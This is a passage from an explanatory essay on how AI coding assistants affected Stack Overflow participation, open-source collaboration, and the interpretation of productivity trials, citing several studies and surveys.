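Questions about new problems increased for a while after ChatGPT's release. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which Sharma and Li looked for questions whose combination of topic tags had never appeared before. These rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. Their data end in 2023, and the whole site now gets fewer than 1,000 questions a month, so the increase can't have lasted.

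The reply is partly right, since most of the lost questions were probably easy and many would have added little to the archive. But an easy question may not have been answered yet, especially if it's about a library released last week, and the answer could save hundreds of people some time.

The site has also been losing people who answer questions. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that users who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers in the year after ChatGPT's release. Users who had mostly asked questions answered more, in words closer to ChatGPT's, but askers accepted a smaller share of these users' answers than before. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors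 found that high-reputation users withdrew at an accelerating rate. Their withdrawal makes the site worse at answering the difficult questions it still gets.

### Joining the site studies to the trials

The site studies show that programmers changed where they ask for help, but don't show that anyone finished a job sooner. The trials measured how long jobs took or how much people produced, but didn't record whether participants stopped posting in public.

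Both the Stack Overflow data and the trials suggest that assistants help most with common, self-contained problems. Stack Overflow lost the most questions about popular languages, such as Python and JavaScript, which had plenty of public code for training models. Burtch and colleagues found smaller losses on topics such as Amazon's cloud services and Docker, a tool for packaging software, where an answer often depends on a company's own setup. In the trials, the biggest time savings came on small, self-contained tasks, and the slowdown came on large projects full of unwritten knowledge. It is therefore plausible that many programmers saved time by asking an assistant instead of posting on Stack Overflow, at least on common problems.

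Some programmers who left the site may be no better off. The developers in the 2025 trial chose to use AI and thought it was helping, but they took 19% longer. Programmers could also leave Stack Overflow because they wrongly believe a chatbot is faster, or because they find it more pleasant than dealing with strangers who close their questions. Question counts can't distinguish these reasons from a real gain in speed.

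Some people still use Stack Overflow alongside AI, so a 99% fall in questions doesn't mean that chatbots have taken over 99% of what the site did. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited less for simple questions, but 16% said they visited more to check the sources of AI answers. People who have left the site entirely are less likely to fill in its survey, so these figures probably understate the decline in use.

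Evidence about individuals is limited. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used Stack Overflow's 2023 survey to compare ChatGPT users with otherwise similar developers, and found the ChatGPT users only 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week. The comparison was not randomized, and the survey took place only half a year after ChatGPT's release.

A randomized trial could test whether AI makes the same person rely less on Stack Overflow, and whether the people who stop using it are the ones who save time. Researchers could log which sites participants open in each condition and how long each task takes. Site visits would be a better measure than questions because they are far more common. In the year before ChatGPT, about 927,000 people posted on Stack Overflow, and they asked around 1.4 questions each, so a trial with 100 such people would see about 12 questions a month even without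 AI.

### The answer nobody else can read

Anyone who has the same problem later can find an answer posted on Stack Overflow, along with comments saying that it no longer works in a newer version. Usually only the person who asked sees a chatbot's answer, so that person may gain while others lose an answer they could have found.

Suppose a chatbot saves a programmer 25 minutes compared with asking the community, and saves the person who would have answered 15 minutes of writing. Together they save 40 minutes. But 200 other people will run into the same problem, and some of them would have needed the public answer.

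net saving = time saved by asker and answerer − later people × share who needed the answer × extra time for each

If a chatbot can solve the problem for all 200 people without the public answer, nothing is lost. If 10% of them need the answer and each spends an extra 30 minutes without it, they lose 600 minutes in total, compared with the 40 minutes the first two people saved. Two stuck people would be enough to erase the gain. These numbers are invented, but the result depends almost entirely on how often a chatbot fails when nobody has written the solution down.

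The share is probably close to zero for old and common problems, since the archive is still there and models have learned from it, but it could be much higher for a bug in a new release. An agent that can read the code and run tests may work out the answer itself, but if 200 people hit the same bug, each person's agent may have to do so separately.

An individual trial can't detect this harm. If 16 developers stop posting for a few months, the site hardly changes, and any change affects people working with and without AI equally, so the difference between the two groups stays the same. Most of the people harmed aren't in the trial at all. Measuring the harm is hardly practical, because researchers would have to randomly assign AI to whole communities that share answers, such as everyone who uses a particular programming language, and then see how well outsiders solved new problems in each.

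The decline may also hurt future models. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that chatbots are reducing the supply of public text needed to train them. Private conversations can partly replace that text, but they belong to the company that runs the chatbot, so new competitors and academic groups can't train on them. So far, models have become far better at programming even as new questions on Stack Overflow have almost dried up. That is good evidence that new questions aren't essential for improving general coding ability, but we can infer less from it about how well a model handles a library released after its training.

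Stack Overflow disputes that the knowledge is disappearing. Its head of community, in a reply reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), says that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of it, since the archive now feeds AI tools. This is a fair point about existing answers, but it doesn't address the answers that people are no longer writing. The company has also launched a test version of an exchange where AI agents share solutions and check one another's. If agents post what they learn there, fixes that now stay private could become public again, but it is too early to know whether they will.

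### Working more alone

There is some evidence that AI also makes programmers collaborate less on shared projects. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025) summarizes a study by Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues, who followed more than 187,000 open-source developers from July 2022 to July 2024. The study focused on maintainers, who look after a project and decide which changes to accept. With access to Copilot, maintainers shifted their effort from managing projects toward writing code. They also worked more independently and spent more time exploring unfamiliar projects, according to another summary from the initiative.

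This evidence is quasi-experimental, which means that access to the tool was decided in a way that resembles random assignment but wasn't controlled by researchers. Maintainers qualified for the Copilot program only if they met a threshold. Those who just qualified should be very similar to those who just missed out, so a sudden difference in behavior at the threshold probably comes from Copilot. This is more convincing than comparing people who chose Copilot with people who didn't, but the result is most reliable for people close to the threshold, and it can be wrong if something else also changes there.

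The study is consistent with the idea that people who can ask a machine have less need to ask each other. It doesn't establish this for community help, because Copilot at first mostly completed lines of code, and managing a project differs from answering strangers' questions. Less management might be an improvement if maintainers dropped tedious paperwork, but it could be a loss if they dropped conversations that helped newcomers learn.

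Programmers can also work alone without sharing less. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* found that Copilot use raised code contributions to open-source projects by 5.9%. Other people and models can learn from public code too, but the code doesn't usually explain why the obvious solution failed, which is often what people asked on Stack Overflow.

### A control group with less help

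Stack Overflow's decline also affects how to interpret future trials. Control groups rely on community sites, so if those sites get worse, the control groups will work more slowly, and coding assistants will look better even if they haven't changed.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes with the web and 80 with AI, a speed ratio of 1.25. Three years later, researchers repeat the trial with the same assistant and a similar task that uses recent software. Nobody has posted about the software's bugs, so the control group now needs 120 minutes. If the AI group still takes 80, the ratio rises to 1.5. If the lack of posts also slows the AI group, to 90 minutes, the ratio is 1.33, which is still higher than in the first trial even though AI users have become slower.

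Each of the two later figures correctly measures what AI adds for somebody working at that time. But the rise from 1.25 to 1.5 does not show progress in AI, and such gains can't be added up over the years, because the starting point changed.

Nobody has measured how large this effect is. It should be small for tasks like the HTTP server, because the old answers about HTTP are still online and still correct. It should be larger for new libraries and recently changed software. Search engines now give control groups some AI help too, which could work in the opposite direction. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 83% of respondents looked for answers by searching online and 70% by asking an AI. A rule against AI therefore now takes away one of programmers' main sources of help and leaves them with online search, which has changed a lot since 2022.

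Researchers could check for this by giving the control group two tasks, one based on software from before 2022 and one on software from the past year. The tasks should be equally hard for people with good documentation. If the control group became slower over successive trials only on the recent software, some of the apparent growth in AI's benefit would come from the decline of the alternatives. Researchers should also report the times in both conditions, because the ratio alone can't show which group changed.
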